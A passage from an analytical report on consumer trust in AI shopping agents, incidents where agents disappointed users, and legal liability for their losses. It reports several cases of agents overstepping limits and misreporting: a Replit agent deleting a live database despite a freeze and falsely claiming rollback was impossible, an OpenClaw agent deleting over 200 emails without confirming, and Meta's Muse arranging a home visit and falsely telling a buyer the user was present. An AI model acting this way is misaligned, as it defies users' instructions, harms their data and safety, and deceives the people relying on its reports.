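| Wright and colleagues | Buy autonomously within set limits | 9% open to it |

Croud and Consumer Reports found similar figures for household essentials, although their surveys were more than six months apart. The apparent conflict between them comes almost entirely from counting everyone who accepted at least one category.

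The lower figures from Gartner and Accenture are harder to explain. Worry about expensive purchases doesn't explain Gartner's 11%, which was for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. The wording may matter, since letting AI make "purchase decisions" suggests letting it choose the product, while Consumer Reports asked about an agent that replaces routine products when they run low. Wright and colleagues also asked about an agent that chooses but waits for approval. People who want help may be less likely to accept full autonomy when they can choose a supervised version instead. Gartner's small sample can't explain the gap on its own, because the margin of error at 11% is only about three points.

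How a question is worded can make a large difference to the answers, even within one survey. According to EuroShop, a retail trade fair, 24% of people in a Bain & Company survey felt comfortable letting AI complete purchases, but 64% had used or would consider using AI for transactions.

SEON's 50% also fits this pattern, since people should be less uncomfortable with a purchase they requested than with one an agent decides to make. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the payments company Ecommpay, in which half of consumers in five European countries would not trust an agent with their card details.

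Some sponsors also choose samples or materials that probably skew the results in favour of agents. Visa surveyed only adults under 66 who shopped online every month and had a payment card, and showed them a video of AI-assisted shopping. Such a survey can be useful to a company looking for its first customers, but it is a poor guide to public opinion.

### What would make people more comfortable

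Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with agents making financial decisions for them. The most popular answers were being able to reach a human who could stop the agent (47%), approving each action (45%), full reimbursement for mistakes (44%) and an easy way to undo actions (43%). These are nearly tied, given a margin of error of about two points. Approving each action was about as popular as reimbursement and undo, which would interrupt people much less.

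A quarter of respondents said that nothing would make them comfortable. If trust is a bet, as Coleman describes it, full reimbursement should win over most people who expect to gain something from an agent, because they would have little left to lose. The survey can't show whether those who still refuse see no gain, doubt that the company would pay, or object to software making these decisions at all.

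People also seem to expect agents to be loyal to them. In *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*, Russell reports a survey by the marketing company Quad in which 75% of respondents said they would trust agents less if money from brands influenced their recommendations. Making an agent better at finding products would not address this concern.

### Age, country and experience

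In SEON's poll, 65% of Boomers but only 34% of Millennials were uncomfortable with an agent using their card. If each generation had about 500 respondents, that gap is far too large to be due to chance, though chance could explain the smaller gap between Generation X (52%) and Generation Z (47%).

Younger adults use AI more than older adults but are also more pessimistic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

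Croud also surveyed about 2,000 people in the UK, which allows a safer comparison between countries than using different polls. In the UK, 56% were open to AI buying for them in at least one category, 13 points fewer than in the US. The difference is too large to be chance, but Croud matched its samples only on age and gender, so the Americans it reached may have been keener on technology.

Experience with AI may make people more comfortable with AI doing some tasks but not others. In the Consumer Reports survey, 47% of recent chatbot users were very comfortable with AI giving driving directions, compared with 25% of everyone else. The figures were 6% and 4% for an algorithm that sets insurance premiums using data from their car. Neither system is an agent acting for the user, but the comparison suggests that people who like using a chatbot won't necessarily trust AI with their money. People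 who already liked AI may also have been more likely to try a chatbot, which could explain part of the difference for directions.

### Answers about something few people have tried

Consumer Reports asked whether people had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules. Only 1% said yes, and 29% weren't sure. Most of those who said yes described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection or scheduled transfers. So nearly everyone who said how comfortable they would be with a financial agent was imagining one.

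Croud reports that 23% of AI users would not be comfortable at any price with instant checkout, which asks for their approval, but only 19% would rule out an agent that buys without asking. Some respondents may have answered this way because they had no clear picture of either kind of purchase. People who use AI frequently don't necessarily understand it well. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about it correctly.

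People's answers could differ from their later behaviour in either direction. Someone who says she would never let an agent buy groceries may change her mind after a friend's agent does it well for a month. In the Accenture survey, 31% said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. Others may say they would happily delegate, then stop after one wrong order. People may also start using an agent without deciding to, because a shop has built one into its app. Many who ask to approve every action may soon approve nearly all of them without reading them, as users of coding agents often do.

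"Uncomfortable" can also mean several things. Someone might be uncomfortable with an agent using their card because they expect it to order the wrong size, or because they think it shouldn't spend their money unasked. When SEON asked about people's main concerns, 20% named a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts, and another 20% named the agent sharing their information without permission. Better security might reassure the first group, but the second group is worried about what the agent itself would do.

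To find out how well these answers predict use, researchers would need to ask people what they would delegate, give them a working agent and money they could keep or lose, and check a few months later what they had let the agent buy.

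## Incidents in which an agent disappointed its user

Unlike most survey answers, incident reports come from people who let an agent act and can say what they told it beforehand. The evidence for most incidents is one post and a few screenshots, but in some cases the agent's supplier also replied or the user later explained what happened.

### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start business software companies. In July 2025 he was trying "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days having an agent from the company Replit build an app for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production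 database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) adds that he had told it to show him all proposed changes first.

These instructions were clear, but Lemkin's experience with the agent was mixed. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he and the agent had made the app's core pages much better that day, and that he had started the day excited "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore had good reason to think the agent was capable, and some reason to predict that it would ignore another freeze. He still expected it to obey, which fits a normative expectation better than a prediction.

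The agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorisation (Fortune, 2025). It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin said the agent had also fabricated reports and user data.

The agent's statement about the rollback was false. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that undid database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

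Masad then announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases can protect live data even if the agent ignores a freeze. Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie" and that he would now challenge what the agent told him because he understood this better. He no longer expected truthful reports, although in his posts he had treated ignoring orders as inexcusable.

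### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students used, on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she gave it her main inbox too.

Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she had told her OpenClaw agent "Confirm before acting". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files.

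*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of its user's emails. Yue learned of the deletions by watching them happen, not from a report by the agent. She repeatedly tried and failed to stop the agent remotely, then ran to the computer.

The likely cause is that Yue's inbox was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session OpenClaw compresses the earlier text to make room. Çıtak reports that Yue's safety instruction was lost this way. The explanation is plausible, but it comes largely from Yue, who also wondered whether she had missed one of the "be proactive" instructions. If it is right, how well an agent follows instructions on small jobs is poor evidence of how it will behave on a big one. People have little experience of this, since a human assistant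 doesn't forget an instruction because there is a lot of mail.

It is unclear whether Yue recovered the emails or whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything afterwards.

### A buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, gave Muse, Meta's new agent, the job of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Associated Press). *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the fullest account of his settings. Robb asked Muse to handle enquiries, gave his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so that Muse could reply without asking him each time. He thought it would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging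 a visit.

Muse had been available for only a few days, so he had no long record of success to judge it by. It isn't known whether he had read Meta's claims about it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that Muse would check with people before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase" and would show them everything it had done and planned to do. It also said that a second agent, the Sentinel, would have to approve whatever Muse sent over the internet. The announcement advertised that Muse could negotiate for people and keep working after they closed the app.

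Muse, an agent selling a keyboard for its user, Robb, agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him the address and arranged a pickup. Robb was out when the buyer arrived late at night, but Muse messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The buyer left without the keyboard.

Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb found out only when Muse told him afterwards. He and the buyer later made amends, but he can't take back the address. He told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

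David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied that Meta had looked into similar reports and found each time that Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. After reviewing Robb's case, he said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said he went through the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He also said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

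### What Robb expected

Robb reacted in both of the ways that Luhmann describes. He corrected his prediction of what Muse would do by giving it a new instruction, much as Ines told her agent to write drafts and never send them. But he also kept his standard. Even after he learned what his permission had covered, he objected that Muse could share his address and set up a visit without asking him to confirm the plan. A user with a purely cognitive expectation would have had no further objection. Because Robb objected to the permission itself, his complaint was mainly against Meta, which designed it.

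Meta's finding covers only whether anything breached the controls. If nothing did, the software did what the setting allowed, and Robb had misunderstood the setting and was the one who needed to learn from the incident. Meta's plan to reword the prompt suggests that it thought other people could misunderstand it too, although a company might also do this to end bad publicity.

Muse found a buyer, bargained with him and gave him the right address. Most of what went wrong came from its lack of restraint. Even if Robb had been at home and the buyer had paid the full price, Robb would probably still have minded a stranger coming to his door at night without his agreement. That would be a clearer case of delegation regret than the email the Virginia Tech students had told their agent to send.

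Muse also fell short in ability. The pickup required someone to hand over the goods, but Muse told the buyer that Robb was there when he wasn't. A more capable agent would have avoided this mistake and might have made the sale, but it could still have invited the buyer without asking.

### What Muse had authority to do

Muse could not have any legal authority of its own. The Restatement is also American, so it can only illustrate how a court in Toronto might reason. It still helps to ask what a human assistant could have done with the same instructions, because the answer differs from step to step.

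| Step | Would a human assistant have had actual authority? |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about the keyboard | Yes, because Robb asked for this |
| Give the address to someone who has agreed to buy | Probably, because that is what a pickup address is for |
| Accept an offer | Unclear, because handling enquiries may not include closing the sale |
| Fix a time for the visit | Probably not, without checking that Robb would be in |
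| Tell the buyer that Robb is there | No, because he had no reason to think it was true |

"Allow Always" doesn't change these answers much. It meant that Robb didn't need to see each reply, but it didn't mean that Robb agreed to whatever the replies might promise. Similarly, an assistant whose employer says he needn't show her every letter can't conclude that he may sell her car by post. Arntz (2026) makes a similar point in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, writing that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to disclose sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. The Sentinel may not have helped for the same reason, if it checked only whether Robb had allowed replies.

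A human assistant would also have had a duty to tell Robb about the visit in advance. A message saying "Someone is coming tonight for the keyboard" would have given him time to cancel.

The buyer couldn't see these limits. The messages came from Robb's account, about Robb's listing, and gave a real address. If a human assistant had sent them, the buyer could have relied on the assistant's apparent authority. If Muse was only a tool, they were Robb's own messages. Either way, the buyer's trip was reasonable, and Robb would probably have had to sell him the keyboard at the agreed price.

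It is harder to say whether Robb's reliance was reasonable. He had entered the address for buyers to use, so he could hardly expect Muse to keep it from all of them. He had more reason to expect Muse to ask him before arranging a visit. Meta had promised that Muse would check with users before sending an email, and inviting a stranger to someone's home is at least as sensitive as sending most emails. But Robb knew he was testing a new product, and the word "Always" should have made him cautious.

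Meta also relied on Robb's tap on "Allow Always" as acceptance of everything the setting covered. That reliance seems the least reasonable of the three, because users of coding agents readily approve prompts they haven't read.

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse already needs the user's approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the store and saved a payment method. Meta probably did not add this rule in response to Robb's case, since it had promised a check before purchases when it launched Muse in September. But agreeing to sell something also commits the user, and in Robb's case the buyer was coming to his home.

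### Two answers about fault

Agency law and the sociological analysis lead to different conclusions about Robb's responsibility to the buyer. Agency law would probably bind Robb to the deal even if he had done nothing wrong, because his account and listing led the buyer to rely on it. In the sociological analysis, which concerns expectations, the buyer could at first blame Robb for inviting him and not being there. Once he knew that Robb had invited nobody, he had more reason to blame Meta. The two men made amends, so the buyer may well have stopped blaming Robb, but that alone wouldn't remove any legal claim he had.

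Robb stood by his expectation and held Meta at fault for the design of the permission. Under agency law, however, the first question would be whether an assistant had arranged a visit without authority and failed to report it. There was no assistant here, and a company that supplies a tool is not the user's agent merely because the tool worked badly. Any claim against Meta would have to rest on something else, such as its promises about Muse.

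People can uphold unreasonable expectations as firmly as reasonable ones, so Luhmann's distinction doesn't settle whether Robb was right to blame Meta. The test in agency law is what a reasonable assistant would have understood from Robb's words and conduct. By that test, he has a strong complaint about the visit but a weak one about the address. Even if a complaint is justified, though, Robb could have nobody to bring it against under agency law.

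The two analyses differ less in Lemkin's case. He had forbidden any change, so a human programmer would have had no authority to delete anything, and no third party had relied on the deletion.

### What the reports can establish

A good incident report can show that a failure occurs and how. In Robb's case, a permission to send replies also covered a template containing his address, a useful detail that the first news stories lacked. On 28 September, Sood left open whether Muse had overstepped a permission, because Robb's screenshots weren't enough to tell. Three weeks later, Robb's account of the review suggested that the permission was broader than it looked. A developer would fix that problem differently from one where an agent ignores its limits.

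An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many news stories repeated this. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs after checking out a shopping cart his agent had filled. The agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent wrote that it had added the eggs without any reason. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked may be just as unfounded as the claim about a misread line.

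Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an automated monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The entry on Yue's emails in the AI Incident Database (2026) is based on a single report and dates from almost four months after the event.

None of these sources can show how often such incidents happen. One unexpected visitor would be worrying if Muse had arranged 1,000 pickups by late September, but might be a sign of unusual reliability if it had arranged a million. Singleton mentioned similar reports, which suggests that Robb wasn't the first to complain, but Singleton didn't say how many there were.

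The people in these incidents are also unusual. Lemkin runs a community of founders, Yue works on AI safety at one of the largest AI companies, and Robb reviews technology for an audience. A seller without followers might have told only friends about the same visitor and waited longer for an answer from Meta. Lemkin and Robb were also experimenting, so they may have given their agents more freedom than most users would.

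The reports don't include users who took more care. Arntz advises sellers to use a public meeting place and to leave automatic sending off if they only want help with writing replies. If a seller did this and nothing happened, nobody wrote about it, so we don't know whether her agent would have invited a stranger to visit without asking her if it had had the chance.

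## Court decisions and laws on who bears the loss

Robb kept his keyboard, and he and the buyer made amends. When a mistake costs more, a bank or a court may have to decide who pays. Courts have rarely dealt with a user's own agent, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about other software and from rules written for simpler programs.

### An airline's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on the page it linked to, nobody could apply after travelling.

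Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also given the link.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

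Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care in negligence because Moffatt was its customer, and its chatbot's statement was plainly wrong. The airline did not explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable for much the same reason. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight.

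Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't say why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on it.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two of the decision's sums are each wrong by C$10 in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

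The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is famous but has little authority, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. In a message to a mailing list of legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have given a scripted answer. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that produced its terms might do better.

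### Why a user's own agent is different

Air Canada's chatbot acted for the airline and gave a customer false information. When a user's own agent orders a $900 printer despite her $200 limit, the shop may have told her nothing false. Her position is closer to the airline's than to the customer's, because she used the software and the shop relied on what it did.

Muse, for example, told the buyer of Robb's keyboard that Robb was at home when he wasn't. If the buyer had paid for a taxi because of that message, *Moffatt* would help the buyer's case more than Robb's, but the buyer would still have to show that Robb had been careless.

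The decision could help a user whose agent gives *her* false information. Suppose a travel agent program reports that a ticket is refundable, and she buys it for that reason. The program's supplier has given its own customer wrong information, much as Air Canada did. But the supplier's terms probably warn that the program makes mistakes, so a court would have to decide whether it was still reasonable for her to rely on the program.

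### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

In a second case, programs made contracts with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and a company called B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs, which then couldn't read prices from other exchanges. That program normally supplied most of the exchange's offers, so the exchange began to run out of them.

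The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best offer came from B2C2's program, which was selling ether for about 10 bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of the program, had set this price in advance, mainly so that the program would keep running safely if other offers disappeared.

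B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether was worth around 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and took unfair advantage. But nobody on either side knew about these trades until the programs had made them.

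In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They found that he had not foreseen any such mistake. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have given more weight to how obviously wrong the price was.

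The majority's approach depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model is different. Its user may have written only one sentence, and the supplier's engineers never considered her printer. Lawyers can predict that courts will extend *Quoine* to such agents, but the case doesn't settle whose knowledge would count.

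The majority also considered what the programmer, or anyone running the program, learned at any time before the contract, and this part of the judgment may prove more useful to users. Suppose a shop shows a monthly instalment in large type, and agents with a $200 limit keep mistaking it for the full price. If the shop notices and leaves the page unchanged to profit from the mistake, that would count against the shop under the majority's reasoning.

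They also stressed that the parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review each contract. That reasoning seems fair for professional traders, but it would be harsher on someone like Robb, who tapped "Allow Always" without understanding what it covered.

### Orders that no person reviewed

In the United States, a user can't escape a contract just because a program made it. This rule comes mainly from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that 49 states have adopted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the Act defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include today's shopping agents. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do.

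Under the Act's official comments, a program is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and allowed courts to adapt. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts still have to decide whether an order that goes against the user's explicit instructions meets that condition.

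The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets people undo some errors. Suppose a customer types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right through its terms.

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this rule also covers purchases by shopping agents, but it fits them poorly. It applies to an error an individual makes in dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent. In the printer case, the user typed "under $200" correctly and her own agent made the error. She could argue that the agent belongs to its supplier, but she still made no error in dealing with it. She would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps her most if the shop knew about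 her limit.

The same paper notes that suppliers use confirmation prompts partly because of this rule. If a prompt counts as a chance to correct an error, a user who approves it without reading it may lose the right to cancel. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they saw one, so a prompt may protect the seller's contract more than it protects the user.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law dealt with unexpected actions more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the program to carry it out. That person can't avoid attribution merely because the result surprised her.

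However, the other party can't rely on the action if the person responsible for it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that she didn't expect it.

In the printer case, the second condition is harder to meet, because the shop sees the order for a $900 printer but not the user's instruction to the agent. An order for 900 printers might make the shop suspicious, but an order for one expensive printer wouldn't. The first condition could also be a problem for experienced users. If a user has often seen her agent ignore limits, and adjusts her predictions after each disappointment as Ines does, she might find it harder to show that she couldn't have expected the agent to do it again.

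### The $900 printer and the payment rules

Even if the user has to honour the contract, she might hope her bank will refund the payment. Federal rules limit what American consumers can lose through unauthorised payments, but they protect her only if her agent's payment counts as unauthorised.

Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card payments to $50. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. If a software agent is only a tool, no other person used the card, so the limit would not apply. If a court instead compared the agent to a human assistant, the bank could argue that the cardholder gave it apparent authority by handing over the card details.

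Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. A consumer whose card is stolen generally loses no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and no more than $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it.

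These limits don't apply if she gave the card or password to the person who made the payment, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official interpretation, a customer who lets a relative or colleague make payments is fully liable for what they spend, even beyond the amount she allowed. This is the closest existing rule to the printer case, though it was written with people in mind.

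| Who makes the $900 payment | Is it unauthorised? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with her stolen debit card | Yes | Settled |
| Her brother, who has her debit card and a $200 limit | No, unless she had already told the bank to stop his payments | Settled |
| Her agent, which has her debit card or bank login and a $200 limit | Probably not | Inferred from the rule for her brother |
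| Her agent, which has her credit card and a $200 limit | Probably not | Inferred from the rules on authority |
| Her agent, after she told the bank it may no longer use her account | Probably | Inferred from the rule for her brother |
| A scammer who takes control of her agent | Probably, but the bank may disagree | Open |

So a $900 theft might cost her $50, while a $900 mistake by her agent could cost her the full price unless the shop takes the printer back. Riedl and Desai say that banks can often reverse a payment when an agent exceeds its authority, but these rules give her a weak basis for demanding a reversal. Rules on billing errors help when a shop charges the wrong amount or sends the wrong goods, but here the shop sent what the agent ordered. Card companies' own dispute procedures may be more generous.

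Consumer advice from late 2026 is similarly cautious. *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, says banks think a customer may have to pay if she authorised an agent and it misunderstood her. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

### What banks told their customers

Banks responded to agents partly by restricting them. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money. Approved connections could still read balances. Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week.

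Later that month, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share their passwords with AI assistants. The bank warned that customers who did so would be "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). In November, Wells Fargo told its customers that they were responsible for what their agents did with their money (PYMNTS, 2026, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*).

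These warnings broadly match the payment rules for cases where an agent misunderstands its user. But customers would be wrong to read them as covering everything that happens after they share a password. As Keverenge notes, the email doesn't override federal protection against unauthorised transfers, and consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a scammer takes over the agent, the customer may still have a claim.

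The word "unauthorised" adds to the confusion. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* uses it for the activity of agents that banks haven't vetted, often because a customer shared her password against the bank's terms. Under the payment rules, authorisation depends on whether the customer gave permission. A bank could therefore call an agent unauthorised and still refuse a refund because the customer authorised the payment.

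PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. If banks had to refund every purchase that went beyond a customer's instructions, some customers who changed their minds could claim a limit they never set. A card with a built-in $200 limit would avoid this.

The banks' position may not last. By 8 December, California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The inquiry doesn't establish that the terms are unlawful. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, thinks there may be gaps in how both federal payment laws apply to agents, though its members have an interest in who fills those gaps.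 Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, so private agreements could settle some of these questions before any court does.

### Suing the company behind the agent

A user who can't recover her money from the shop or the bank may want to sue the agent's supplier. A California law passed in 2025 removes one possible obstacle. According to Baker McKenzie, it bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rivers attributed a similar argument to Air Canada.

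The law removes a defence but doesn't give the user a claim, so she would still have to show that the supplier had broken a promise, been careless or sold a defective product. The supplier can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that she was partly at fault, for example by turning off the approval prompts.

The law also applies to anyone who used the AI. If an agent harms a third party, its user can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. In California, neither Robb nor Meta could have used that defence against the buyer.

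The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

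This test is closer to Luhmann's normative expectations than to his cognitive ones, because it depends on what people are entitled to expect rather than what they predict. How the manufacturer presents the product also matters, so Meta's promise that Muse would check with people before sensitive actions could help show what safety its users were entitled to expect.

But the directive leaves out most of the losses that shopping agents cause. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the extra $700 for the printer. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone either, so Robb couldn't have claimed under it for the disclosure of his address. He might have had a claim if the visitor had injured him, but he would have had to show that a defect in Muse caused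 the injury.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used even partly for work. A supplier could be liable if its agent destroyed someone's only copies of her family photos, but not if it deleted a company's customer database, as Replit's agent did to Lemkin's. An inbox that contains both family letters and work email may also fall outside the directive. Other laws, including contract law, may still cover losses that the directive excludes.

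### New cases and bills about users' own agents

Baker McKenzie found few American laws or court decisions that explicitly mention AI agents. One of the closest cases is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon claims that Comet entered password-protected parts of its site and disguised itself as a person browsing.

A district court ordered a temporary halt, finding that Amazon was likely to win under federal and California computer-fraud laws. The court rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent automatically has its user's permission to enter a site. By mid-2026 the order was on hold during an appeal. The case is about access, not who pays for a wrong purchase. If Amazon wins, a shop could be entitled to turn away an agent even when its user has given it clear instructions.

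Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026 in Congress. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would require users' permission to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and would require agents to keep records of their actions. Such records could help a user prove that she had set a $200 limit, but they wouldn't determine whether she, the shop or the supplier should pay the other $700.

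Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test consumer protection laws and lead to lawsuits. That is likely, but their prediction doesn't cover who will win.

### Disputes that never reach a court

Decided cases are a poor sample of the times software fails people. Moffatt waited about 15 months from the first application to the decision, for C$650.88 in damages. Many people would have given up over a similar amount. B2C2 and Quoine, by contrast, were fighting over thousands of bitcoins.

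Many disputes also end privately. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a Reddit post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. If the post is true, the dispute raised a good legal question about whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, but it produced no judgment to cite. In the United States, contract terms requiring private arbitration keep many other disputes out of public view.

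People also can't sue over losses they haven't noticed, such as selling something for less because they used a weaker agent, or paying more for a printer because a hidden sponsorship led their agent to pass over a cheaper one.

Courts mostly compensate for losses they can measure, so people like Marta will rarely bring cases. Even if she is right that nobody should write to a conference organiser in her name without asking her, she would have almost no measurable loss to claim.
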